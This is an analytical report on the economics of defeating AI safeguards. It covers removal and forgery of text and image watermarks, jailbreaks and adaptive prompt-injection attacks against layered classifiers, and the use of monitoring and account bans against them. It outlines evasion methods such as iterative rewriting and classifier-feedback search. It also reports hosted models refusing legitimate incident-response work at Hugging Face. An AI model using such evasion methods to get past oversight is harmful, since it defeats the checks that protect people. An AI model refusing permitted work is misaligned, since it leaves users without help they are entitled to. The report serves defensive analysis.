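The detector needs the key but not the language model. It rebuilds the list at each position and counts how many words were on it. If half the vocabulary is marked, human writing hits the list about half the time by chance. The z-score measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formula, where *T* is the number of words, *γ* is the share of the vocabulary marked, and *G* is the number of marked words found:

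*z = (G − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)*

If half the vocabulary is marked, 200 words of human text should contain about 100 marked words, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. For a 200-word passage with 130 marked words, *z* is 30 ÷ 7.07, or 4.24. If someone rewrites the passage and leaves 112 marked words, *z* falls to 12 ÷ 7.07, or 1.70.

An unmarked text scores above 4 about 3 times in 100,000. A detector with a threshold of 4 would flag the original passage but miss the rewrite. Lowering the threshold to 1.645 would catch the rewrite, but it would also flag 5 percent of human writing. A university that checked 10,000 human-written essays at the lower threshold would wrongly flag about 500 of them.

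Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. The number of marked words grows in proportion to the text's length, while chance variation in that number grows only with the square root of the length. A spread-spectrum receiver improves its signal-to-noise ratio in a similar way, by adding up more chips.

| Length | *z* with 65% marked words | *z* after a rewrite that leaves 56% |
|---|---|---|
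| 50 words | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 200 words | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 800 words | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| 1,200 words | 10.4 | 4.2 |

An amount of rewriting that hides the watermark in a 200-word passage would fail to hide it in a 1,200-word essay. The attacker has to rewrite longer texts more thoroughly, until the share of marked words falls close to half.

The developer could also strengthen the mark by forbidding unmarked words altogether, in which case sixteen words would be enough for a z-score of 4. But the model would have to write a wrong word whenever the right one was unmarked.

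### Watermarks that do not favor any words

Even a mild preference for marked words changes the text slightly. Another family of watermarks, which began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, avoids this. A model normally uses a random number to choose between words that are about equally likely, such as "overcast" and "grey". In these schemes, the key and the preceding words determine that number.

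Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as varied, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards whether they match its digits. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method of this kind. Its detector also looks for more matches than chance would produce, so short texts and heavy rewriting still defeat it.

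### Image watermarks and signed metadata

Google's SynthID-Image uses one trained program to add a faint pattern to an image's pixels and another to detect it. Google designed the pattern to survive cropping and compression, but *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites work by Han and colleagues in which even basic alterations weakened the signal.

Image files can also carry a signed note about their origin in the metadata, the information stored alongside the picture. The usual standard is C2PA, which some cameras use too. Nobody can make a valid note for a different picture without the signing key, but a screenshot of the original picture doesn't include the note.

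### Removal and forgery

Someone who removes a watermark wants AI output to pass as human work. Each text takes labor or computing to disguise, and its quality may suffer. An 8-billion-parameter model needs only about 43 trillion operations to read and rewrite a 1,000-word essay, which takes less than half a second at 100 trillion operations a second. An open-weight model without a watermark can do this, so the developer of the watermarked model can't block the rewriting.

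The loss of quality may matter more. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that rewriters can't see which words carry the watermark, so they have to change many of them, which could make the text worse.

Watermarking a text costs the developer even less than rewriting it costs the attacker. Anthropic says its watermark needs no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed. If only computing costs are counted, the cost-exchange ratio for each text could therefore be well above 1, which favors the defender. But whatever the ratio, almost anyone with a reason to disguise a text can afford to remove the watermark when removal costs a fraction of a cent.

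A forged watermark appears on something the model didn't write. The forger may spend little, but a writer may be falsely accused of using AI, or a developer may be blamed for an abusive text. A watermark that survives heavy editing makes this worse, because it also survives when someone changes a few words to make a harmless answer offensive.

People can also accidentally put a misleading watermark on their own work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could cause those drafts to be marked as AI work. According to Anthropic, light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for detection, but a translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. The detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

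### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can stop every determined attacker. They distinguish weak watermarks, which survive only specified changes such as a limited number of word swaps, from strong ones. To remove a strong watermark, an attacker with realistic computing power would have to make the output significantly worse. They prove that a strong watermark is impossible if two premises hold:

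- The attacker can judge how good an answer is.
- He can make small random changes that have some chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

The proof relies on the detector's low false positive rate. A detector that rarely flags human writing must treat nearly all good answers as unmarked. If its false positive rate is 3 in 100,000, an answer unconnected to the key has a 99.997 percent chance of passing as unmarked. The attacker starts from a marked answer and repeatedly changes it, keeping only the changes that preserve its quality. Eventually the text is so different from the original that it is also unconnected to the key. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which watermark the developer used.

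Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks, using news passages written by a model with 7 billion parameters. The average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. All three averages ended below the 1.645 threshold, but the first two were close enough to it that a fair share of individual texts probably stayed above it. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. The average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, slightly favoring the originals. These scores cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how often the method failed or ruined a text.

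### Testing the two premises

Zhang and colleagues defend the premise about judging quality by saying that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one. The attacker can also ask the watermarked model to grade the result. This defense is plausible for an essay or a news story, but weaker for texts in which a small error, such as a wrong dose in medical advice, is serious and hard to spot. The attacker and an automated judge may both miss the error, and GPT-4's overall preferences would not reliably reveal it. However, a propagandist may not care about new errors, and a student may accept a few.

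The premise about small changes fails when a question has only one right answer, such as the solution to a set of equations, but watermarking fails there too because it needs several good answers to choose from. Cases in between, such as a long computer program, are harder to settle. Changing one part of the program may require changing several others at once, so a series of small steps might take very long to reach a different working version. The experiments on news passages don't test this.

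The theorem also allows the attacker to change the content. This is fine for a student who needs only an essay that would earn the same grade, but someone passing off a fake memo may need to keep exactly what it says, which leaves fewer options. Earlier tests of paraphrasing had mixed results because paraphrases often left parts of the text intact or lowered its quality.

So both premises seem to hold for ordinary prose, which is what most people would want to disguise. Zhang and colleagues expect the premises to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since a better model is also a better judge. Their theorem doesn't imply that removal is always easy, though, and even a weak watermark can take some effort to remove.

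### What cryptographic watermarks promise

Some watermarks have cryptographic guarantees, but these concern other properties. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2023 scheme by Christ and colleagues whose output is practically impossible to tell from unmarked output without the key, which guarantees that the mark doesn't lower quality on average. A scheme by Fairoze and colleagues embeds a digital signature that anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can create, which makes forgery much harder.

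Neither guarantee means that the watermark will survive a thorough rewrite. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that detection requires a long enough passage that is identical or close to what the model wrote. An attacker needs the key to read an encrypted message, but he can remove a watermark by changing enough of the text, even if the scheme follows Kerckhoffs's principle perfectly.

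### From a trial on Gemini to a legal duty

Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and published the results in 2024. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text. The trial did not test whether the watermark could withstand an attacker.

By September 2024, OpenAI had scrapped its plan to watermark ChatGPT's text, after a company survey found that almost 30 percent of users would use the service less if it did so, according to Search Engine Journal. Losing even a small part of that business would cost far more than the computing needed for watermarking. A legal duty on every provider reduces this risk, because customers who leave would find that the main competitors mark their text too.

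Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make the marks detectable. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The law firm Ropes & Gray attributes the later date to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in June. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) lists the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

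Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), marks should withstand both "common alterations and adversarial attacks". If Zhang and colleagues are right, no provider can fully achieve this for ordinary prose. But the law requires only what is technically feasible, taking cost into account, and providers don't have to use techniques that are not yet available. Source code and standard editing are exempt, and the Commission gives translation as an example of standard editing. Claude's watermark on translated text therefore goes further than the guidelines require.

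The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) offers providers a way to show that they comply. It acknowledges that no single technique is enough in most cases. For images, audio and video, it requires both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, so the watermark may survive a screenshot that strips the metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and only for text longer than 200 tokens.

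That is about 150 words, according to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026). Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says watermarking affects quality only in very short texts. By the formula above, a text in which 65 percent of tokens are marked reaches a z-score of 4 at about 180 tokens, so a much lower limit would also have produced many unreliable results. But many social media posts are shorter than 150 words, and a propaganda campaign could consist entirely of posts that the code exempts from marking.

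About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July. The signatories to its section on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, though the mark may be unreliable on six older ones if a customer changes certain settings. Anthropic applies the marks worldwide because it has no durable way to limit them to Europe.

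Most readers still can't check a text for Claude's watermark, because the detector is open only to approved organizations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools. The code allows this for text because the results can mislead people who don't know how to interpret them. Restricting access also improves security, since an attacker with a detector can check whether he has removed the mark. But it makes the watermark less useful to people who come across a suspicious text.

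### Robustness tests in 2026

Tests published in 2026 mostly support the pessimists. *MarkNull* (2026) tried several removal methods on Google's SynthID-Image. The watermark resisted one method but failed badly against more advanced ones. The test used only 20 images and relied on Gemini to check for the watermark, because Google doesn't publish its detector. These results are too limited to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a leading commercial watermark can be removed.

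*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that attackers can cheaply erase image watermarks or replace them with others. According to the paper, adding and removing a watermark are nearly the same problem, since both require a small change to the image that alters the detector's result. If so, the attacker's computing cost per image should be close to the defender's, with a cost-exchange ratio near 1. The paper also cites evidence that attackers do better when they know which watermarking method was used, even without its key.

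For audio, *LambdaMark* (2026) reports that no existing watermark it tested survived every removal attempt. Its own watermark, which is tied to the meaning of a recording rather than to details of the sound wave, held up better. The designers ran these tests themselves, and the tamper-resistant training method TAR also looked strong until outsiders tested it.

### Identification friend or foe

Air forces have a similar problem identifying aircraft, because a radar echo doesn't show whose aircraft it is. Since World War II they have used identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station or another aircraft sends a radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically sends a coded reply.

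A missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. On March 23, 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. British investigators concluded that the Tornado's IFF system had probably failed. The battery's crew had also mistaken the aircraft for an incoming missile, so the missing reply was only part of the cause.

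A missing watermark is similarly weak evidence that a person wrote an essay. If AI wrote 300 of 1,000 essays, and 200 of those still carry a readable mark, then 100 of the 800 unmarked essays are by AI. The missing mark lowers the chance that AI wrote an essay from 30 percent to 12.5 percent.

An enemy can also exploit IFF replies. Many RAF bomber crews left their IFF sets on over Germany because they believed the signal interfered with searchlights. German stations learned to trigger the sets and tracked the bombers by their replies. In Vietnam, American fighters identified North Vietnamese MiGs in the same way.

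Copying a reply is harder with modern military IFF because each encrypted query contains a new challenge, so an old recording gives the wrong answer. An enemy may still try to relay the query to a friendly aircraft and pass on its reply. A text watermark can't respond to new challenges, because the text is fixed once the model has written it.

IFF also has the advantage that friendly pilots want their own side to recognize them, whereas someone who passes off AI text as their own wants the watermark to go undetected. Signed metadata on genuine photographs is closer to IFF, because a news agency that wants readers to trust its pictures has good reason to keep the signature intact.

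### Uses that survive cheap removal

Even when removal tools are free, a watermark can still work if the people handling the content have no reason to remove it. Many people who post AI pictures or publish AI-written product descriptions aren't trying to fool anyone, and a platform that reads the marks can label this material automatically.

Zhang and colleagues give other examples. A developer can use watermarks to keep AI text out of the data for its next model, since few people would disguise AI text just to get it into that data. A watermark can also trace exact copies of a text or picture. Having to rewrite an essay may discourage a student with an hour before a deadline from cheating, although this deterrent will weaken as rewriting tools improve.

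Watermarks are much less useful for catching a disinformation campaign, whose operators have the resources to rewrite everything or use an unmarked model. They also can't settle an accusation against one person. A watermark in a student's essay could mean that Claude wrote it or that Claude translated the student's own draft, so a teacher would need other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation about the essay.

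## The argument that attack is structurally cheaper, premise by premise

Defeating a safeguard can cost a fraction of a cent, as with rewriting a watermarked essay, or take many hours of expert work, as with the best-defended hosted models. Many security researchers nevertheless expect attackers to keep a cost advantage over every kind of safeguard. The strongest version of their argument has five premises. The developer has to close every gap, because an attacker needs only one. Once someone finds a gap, others can copy the attack for nothing. The attacker moves second, and so can study the finished safeguard and tailor an attack to it. The developer has to screen everybody's requests and ends up refusing some harmless ones. AI is making the search for gaps cheap.

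*SoK*, a 2026 survey of jailbreaks and defenses by Xu, Hu and colleagues, argues that attacks are "inherently easier to devise" because an attacker needs only one path that works, whereas defenders must guard against a broad and changing range of threats. Ross Anderson, whose textbook describes the escalation between radars and jammers, gave a numerical example in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. A defender with 10 million hours of testing a year finds 100,000 bugs in a large program, while a lone attacker finds one. The chance that the defender has found that particular bug is only 10 percent, which implies that the program has about a million bugs.

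The attacker's advantage would be structural if all five premises held regardless of what developers built. But there is a serious objection to each premise, and most of these objections depend on the developer hosting the model.

### One gap or several in a row

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects that defenders do much more than look for gaps. They can isolate a program so that an attacker who breaks it needs a second flaw to get any further. They can also detect an intruder and cut short his time in the system.

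Stacked safeguards are meant to work in a similar way. As with radars on several bands, what a second layer adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers with miss rates *p₁* and *p₂*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses:

*chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]*

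For two layers that each miss 10 percent, it gives these results:

| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss | Average tries to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 31 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |

So even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of the second layer.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the correlation between misses by different safeguards on AI agents, which can delete a database or publish a password with a single command. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent of 560 commands that should have been blocked. If their misses had been independent, 1.1 percent of the commands would have got past both judges, but 5.2 percent did, a correlation of about 0.43. When a judge was paired with a list of 174 forbidden text patterns, only 1.3 percent got past both, close to the 1.4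 percent expected if their misses were independent, even though the list alone missed 13.4 percent, more than either judge.

A developer would therefore gain more from adding a crude safeguard of a different kind than from adding another good one of the same kind. Improving an existing layer can also be wasted effort. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule list's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that the old rules and a group of three judges had all missed.

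However, nobody wrote Yang's commands to evade these safeguards. An attacker who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them, and then the list's independence gives no protection. Even without an attacker, the list missed 52.9 percent of commands in a collection from areas its rules did not target.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attacks that adapted to each safeguard. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. Without any safeguard, the main attack succeeded 74 percent of the time. One classifier cut this to 3 percent, another safeguard cut it to 65 percent, and the other five made no measurable difference. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got past that classifier 19 percent of the time. The combined safeguards also did worse than predicted from separate tests of each one. They let more attacks through wherever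 the comparison was precise enough to tell, and they refused 83 percent of harmless test prompts instead of the predicted 60 percent.

One of the seven was a linear probe on the model's internal state. It separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but it blocked none of the attacks. This counts against Anthropic's argument that a model's activations are much harder to manipulate than its text. But the attackers in this test could check the probe's classifications on their own machine as often as they liked, which users of a hosted model can't do.

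Whether one gap is enough therefore depends on how the safeguards are designed. The developer of a hosted model decides how many gaps an attacker has to exploit together, and can raise that number by choosing layers that fail for different reasons. An attacker who needs help with a long process also has to get a usable answer at nearly every step, so in that case the defender needs to succeed only once. Anderson is still right that testing can't prove that no gap remains, and Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". But even if a gap always exists, the cost-exchange ratio depends on how much it costs to find it.

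### Copying an attack and copying a patch

Copying a jailbreak costs almost nothing, but so does deploying a patch to every user of a hosted model. Publishing an attack also alerts the developer, so its finder has a reason to keep it secret.

Suppose a group spends $14,000 to find a jailbreak and uses it ten times a day. If the group keeps the method secret and the developer takes 200 days to notice, each use costs $7. If the group publishes it and the developer blocks it after three days, the group gets only 30 uses, at about $467 each. A thousand strangers using it at the same rate would get 30,000 uses for free in those three days. Publishing therefore raises the finder's cost per use, but it can still do a lot of damage in a short time.

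Developers try to learn of attacks before they spread. Anthropic pays for some jailbreak reports and is setting up a team to watch for serious jailbreaks around the clock. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes how easily someone could obtain the technique, so a method already online would rank as more severe than the same method known only to one specialist.

A patch has two weaknesses that a repaired radar does not. First, it can't undo answers the model has already given. A repaired radar protects against the next raid, but someone who wanted one working procedure for a nerve agent already has it when the patch arrives. Second, a patch covers only one company's models, while an attack may work on several. Ehghaghi and colleagues had only modest success carrying attacks from one small model to another, so this second weakness may be less serious.

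The premise that only attackers have this advantage is false for hosted models, provided the patch covers variations on the attack as well as its exact wording. For open-weight models the advantage is structural, because nobody has to install the patch.

### Who gets the last move

The best evidence that attackers benefit from moving second comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses. Two were mainly for jailbreaks, and the others were mostly for prompt injection, usually through instructions planted in an email or web page that a model reads for a user. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defense, most of the rates rose above 90 percent.

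The attack success rate rose from as little as 1 percent to more than 95 percent against two defenses that gave the model extra instructions, and from 2 to 96 percent against one that trained the model on known attacks. Three of the four classifiers tested failed more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth failed 71 percent of the time. Combining several did not solve the problem.

Secrecy gave a little protection to MELON, a defense that relies partly on a hidden prompt. Attacks that did not account for its design succeeded 76 percent of the time, while attacks by someone who knew the design succeeded 95 percent of the time. Hiding the design therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A published paper describes MELON's design, so this small benefit is roughly what Kerckhoffs's principle would lead one to expect.

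On a selected set of tasks, the team's automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the people in a public competition succeeded, between them, on every task. However, more than 500 people took part, and a task counted if any of them managed it, so a lone attacker would do worse.

These results show that a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of how a defense will do against new ones. They don't show that attacking takes few resources, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know only whether each defense would break and deliberately set no limit on computing. They also stopped after the attacker's turn. Germany's radars would also look hopeless if judged only by the first night of Window. In a real contest the defender gets to respond, and the defender of a hosted model can also watch the attack as it happens.

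Monitoring matters because searching for an attack produces activity that developers can detect. The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), set off many flags before it succeeded. The Institute advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one separately.

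Suppose such a search sets off 50,000 flags and the developer closes an account after 20. The attacker then needs 2,500 accounts. At $2 each they cost $5,000, more than ten times the few hundred dollars that the queries cost. The real price of an account is uncertain, and the attacker may be able to do some of the work on a similar, unmonitored open-weight model. But the developer can raise the attacker's account costs without improving the classifier.

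Monitoring has its own costs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company keeps customers' data from that model for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and that this "carries real costs for us with customers". Its stated aim is to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce, then to detect and stop the ones that succeed, so the strategy depends on responding after an attacker has got past the initial safeguards.

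When the developer keeps control of the model, the attacker's advantage from moving second depends on the system's design, especially on how quickly the developer notices and repairs a break. With open weights, the developer can't repair copies that attackers already have.

### Paying for everyone's requests

A developer has to screen every request to catch a few attacks. Anthropic's latest published classifier system refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, which sounds negligible. On a service with a billion requests a day, it is 500,000 refusals. How many of them are mistakes depends on how common attacks are. The table assumes that the classifier catches 95 percent of attacks and that total refusals stay at 500,000:

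| Attacks as a share of requests | Attacks blocked per day | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 950 | 499,050 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,500 | 490,500 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95,000 | 405,000 | 19% |

If attacks are as rare as one in a million requests, the developer would have to cut its false refusal rate by a factor of about 500 before even half of its refusals were correct. It would also be hard for people to pick out the false refusals afterwards, because checking 500,000 refusals at one minute each would take more than 1,000 reviewers a full eight-hour day.

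The attacker pays for none of this. But a service that handles a billion requests a day also earns money from them, so the figure that matters to the developer is the safeguards' cost per request. Anthropic has already cut the computing part of that cost to about 1 percent of the cost of running the model.

Developers can also reduce false refusals over time. Anthropic accepted the very broad biology classifier on Fable 5 because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, with advice from outside experts, to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow. The first version hindered biologists and the rewrite took skilled labor, but neither burden was permanent.

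### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Most false refusals are a nuisance, but some come at a very bad time. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The hosted models they tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

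The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, so no stolen passwords left the company. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

Talos, Cisco's security research group, treats the incident as an example of "guardrail asymmetry", in which companies that defend their networks with hosted models lose time to refusals, while intruders choose a model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI has said that a combination of its models drove the break-in, and Talos reports that it happened during a test for which OpenAI had removed the safeguards.

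In this report's terms, nobody attacked a safeguard. Hugging Face's staff were ordinary users who ran into false refusals, and the intruder had no safeguard to get past. The incident is good evidence that refusals can hurt the people they are meant to protect, but it doesn't show how much effort a jailbreak takes. Talos says the switch delayed the response, though Hugging Face's account doesn't mention a delay. Hugging Face runs open-weight models as part of its business, and a hospital in the same position might have had nothing to switch to.

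Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommends that companies choose and test a model of their own before they need it. A developer could also vet security teams in advance and give them looser safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The case also shows a risk of monitoring across many exchanges, since a company that pastes thousands of attack commands into a chatbot looks exactly like a user who should be banned.

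The developer incurs costs on all traffic because any system that screens requests has to check the harmless ones too. This is structural, but the size of the cost depends on the system's design. Users like Hugging Face bear part of the cost, so a cost-exchange ratio based on the developer's accounts will understate the cost of the defense.

### Cheap search for both sides

Xu and colleagues found that most jailbreak methods still depended on human guidance and were expensive to scale. That dependence is decreasing, since the February attack started without a human-written jailbreak. But a developer can run the same search on its own safeguards before release, without losing accounts.

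Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who gains when both sides invest more. In their example, a country builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is almost useless because invaders can go around it, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. They found the same pattern in a model of software flaws, where more effort on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

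In the model, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, and the defender fixes whatever he finds. The number of working flaws that the attacker can expect to hold is:

*A × (N − D) ÷ N*

Anderson's example fits the same formula. If there are a million bugs and the attacker finds one while the defender finds 100,000, the attacker expects to hold 0.9 of a working bug, because the defender has covered a tenth of the system. If the defender covered nine-tenths, the attacker's expectation would fall to 0.1. Anderson and the two later authors therefore agree on the arithmetic but differ over how much of the system a defender can ever cover.

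The model assumes that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. That is a reasonable simplification for software, but Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A patch may stop only one version of an attack, or may block so many harmless requests that the developer can't use it. The last column of this table changes the model so that the developer manages to close only half of the gaps it finds. The system has 100 gaps, and both sides put in equal effort:

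| Gaps each side finds | Attacker's working gaps if the developer closes all it finds | If the developer closes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

In the original model, the attacker does best when each side has found half the gaps, and beyond that point cheaper search hurts him. In the changed version, cheaper search always helps him. Whether AI-driven search favors attackers therefore depends less on the search than on how many of the discovered gaps a developer can close at a tolerable cost.

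The model also assumes that the number of flaws is limited and that no new ones appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the defender wins in the long run only by finding flaws faster than new ones appear. AI companies release new AI models every few months, and each may bring new gaps. It is also unclear whether the number of jailbreaks is limited in any useful sense, since there are endless ways to phrase a request, although the number of distinct weaknesses behind them may be much smaller.

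The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than people working separately do, which would help the defender. If attackers and developers search with similar AI models, the developer may already have found much of what the attackers will find.

The little evidence available doesn't support the claim that attackers benefit more when search takes little effort. Davies measured a rise in expert hours during a period when both sides had better AI to search with. Whether this premise holds depends on design, mainly on whether a fix blocks a whole class of attacks or only one example.

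### Is there a cost that no design removes?

No radar designer can take away the jammer's advantage of a one-way path. The five premises come out differently for the three kinds of AI safeguard:

| Premise | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gap is enough | Depends on how independently the layers fail | Structural, since users can switch off outside layers | Structural for ordinary prose |
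| Attacks are free to copy | False as a one-sided advantage | Structural | Structural for text already in circulation |
| The attacker moves second | Depends on monitoring and speed of repair | Structural | Structural for text already in circulation |
| The defender pays on all traffic | Structural, but the amount depends on design | False, since the developer screens nothing | Mostly false, since marking costs almost nothing |
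| AI makes search cheap | Depends on how much each fix closes | Favors the attacker after release | Favors the attacker, since better models rewrite better |

For hosted models, the nearest thing to the two-way path is that harmful and harmless people can send the same words. Suppose 1,000 people ask how a certain piece of malware hides on a computer, and one of them is a criminal. A classifier that judges only the text has to answer all of them or refuse all of them, however good it is. The least that the developer and its users can lose on each such request is:

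*the smaller of (harmful share × damage from an answer) and (harmless share × cost of a refusal)*

Suppose one in 1,000 people making a request is a criminal, answering a criminal does $10,000 of damage on average, and refusing a harmless user costs $5. Answering then costs an average of $10 per request and refusing costs about $5, so the developer should refuse, even though 999 harmless users go without help for every criminal refused. If only one in 10,000 is a criminal, answering costs $1 per request and the developer should answer, even though some criminals will get help. A better classifier would not change the average cost of answering or refusing.

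This burden comes from the task, as the radar's does. But it doesn't give attackers a lasting advantage, because someone who sends an innocent question gets only the answer that innocent people get. The developer can also use information beyond the text, such as who the user is, much as a missile designer adds inertial guidance. The burden then shifts to running the checks, and to people who have a good reason to ask but haven't passed them. Nobody has measured how much real traffic is ambiguous in this way, so there is no equation for the burden like the jamming equation, which gives an answer in watts.

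Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer change or withdraw the copies that attackers hold, and no safeguard inside the model can alter that. Still, no theorem rules out a model that would be very expensive to retrain for harmful use, and leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data at least forces the attacker to supply it. So far, though, outside testers have broken every built-in defense they have seriously tried to break, at prices many attackers could afford.

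Watermarking is the safeguard that comes closest to having a general law, because the theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies, for ordinary prose, even to watermarks not yet invented. However, the theorem doesn't quantify the cost of removal, so it leaves open whether an attacker will spend more on removing a watermark than the developer spent on adding it.

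## Which lasting designs carry over to AI safeguards

All five designs that lasted in electronic warfare have counterparts among the safeguards on hosted models. Most of these counterparts require the developer to act after release, so they do little for open-weight models.

### Detectors the attacker can't inspect

A classifier that stays on the developer's servers is the closest equivalent to a changeable key. An attacker may have read how the developer built it, but he doesn't have its parameters or threshold, and the developer can replace both.

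Unlike a good key, though, a classifier leaks information with every use. A nearly correct key works no better than a random one, so a failed guess reveals almost nothing, but an attacker who makes enough attempts against a classifier can tell whether he is getting closer. Such feedback can greatly shorten a search. Someone guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 needs about 500 guesses on average if he hears only "wrong", but at most 10 if he hears "higher" or "lower". The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 needed only the system's outward responses.

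*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists two later results. In April the Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS credits the February technique with making jailbreaks easier to find, but doesn't establish that the testers used it in either case. The testers were also specialists, and presumably didn't have to worry about account bans.

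A developer could replace its detector every week, but an attacker who needs six hours to beat the new one would have the rest of the week to use the attack. The developer could also choose at random among several detectors for each request. With four detectors, an attack that beats only one of them has a 25 percent chance of succeeding on each try and a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Running all four on every request would force the attacker to beat them all at once, but would take four times as much computation. Random choice does more to slow the search for an attack, because the same request can get different results and the attacker has to repeat his tries to tell progress from luck.

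Frequency hopping works better than this for two reasons. First, a jammer that hits the right channel disrupts only a fraction of a second of the transmission and then has to guess again, whereas a jailbreaker who gets through once keeps the answer. Second, a spread-spectrum receiver has an exact copy of the pattern it is looking for, but a classifier must recognize harmful requests that nobody has written before, and harmless users have no key to mark their requests as safe.

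### Whether the layers fail separately

Most developers of strong hosted models already layer refusal training and classifiers, much as electronic warfare combines independent sensors, but the evidence that these layers fail independently is weak. In Yang's test, two language models judging the same commands shared many of their misses, and Anthropic trained its probe and its second-stage classifier on largely the same data.

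Two teams tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the same summer. FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of mostly known techniques and found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy. If the Institute's testers faced the full set of safeguards, a single method got past all the layers.

The results for Fable 5 are also mixed. SecurityWeek reports that a pre-launch bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. Three weeks after launch, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found one, so the company must have regarded the Institute's jailbreak as narrower. None of these tests shows which layer missed which attack.

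A layer that doesn't read the text is more likely to fail independently of the layers that do. Adding one is more like pairing a radar with an infrared sensor than adding a second radar. Anthropic lists access controls and later review of usage alongside its classifiers and refusal training. Even if a request is perfectly disguised, the account behind it may have sent 300 flagged requests the day before.

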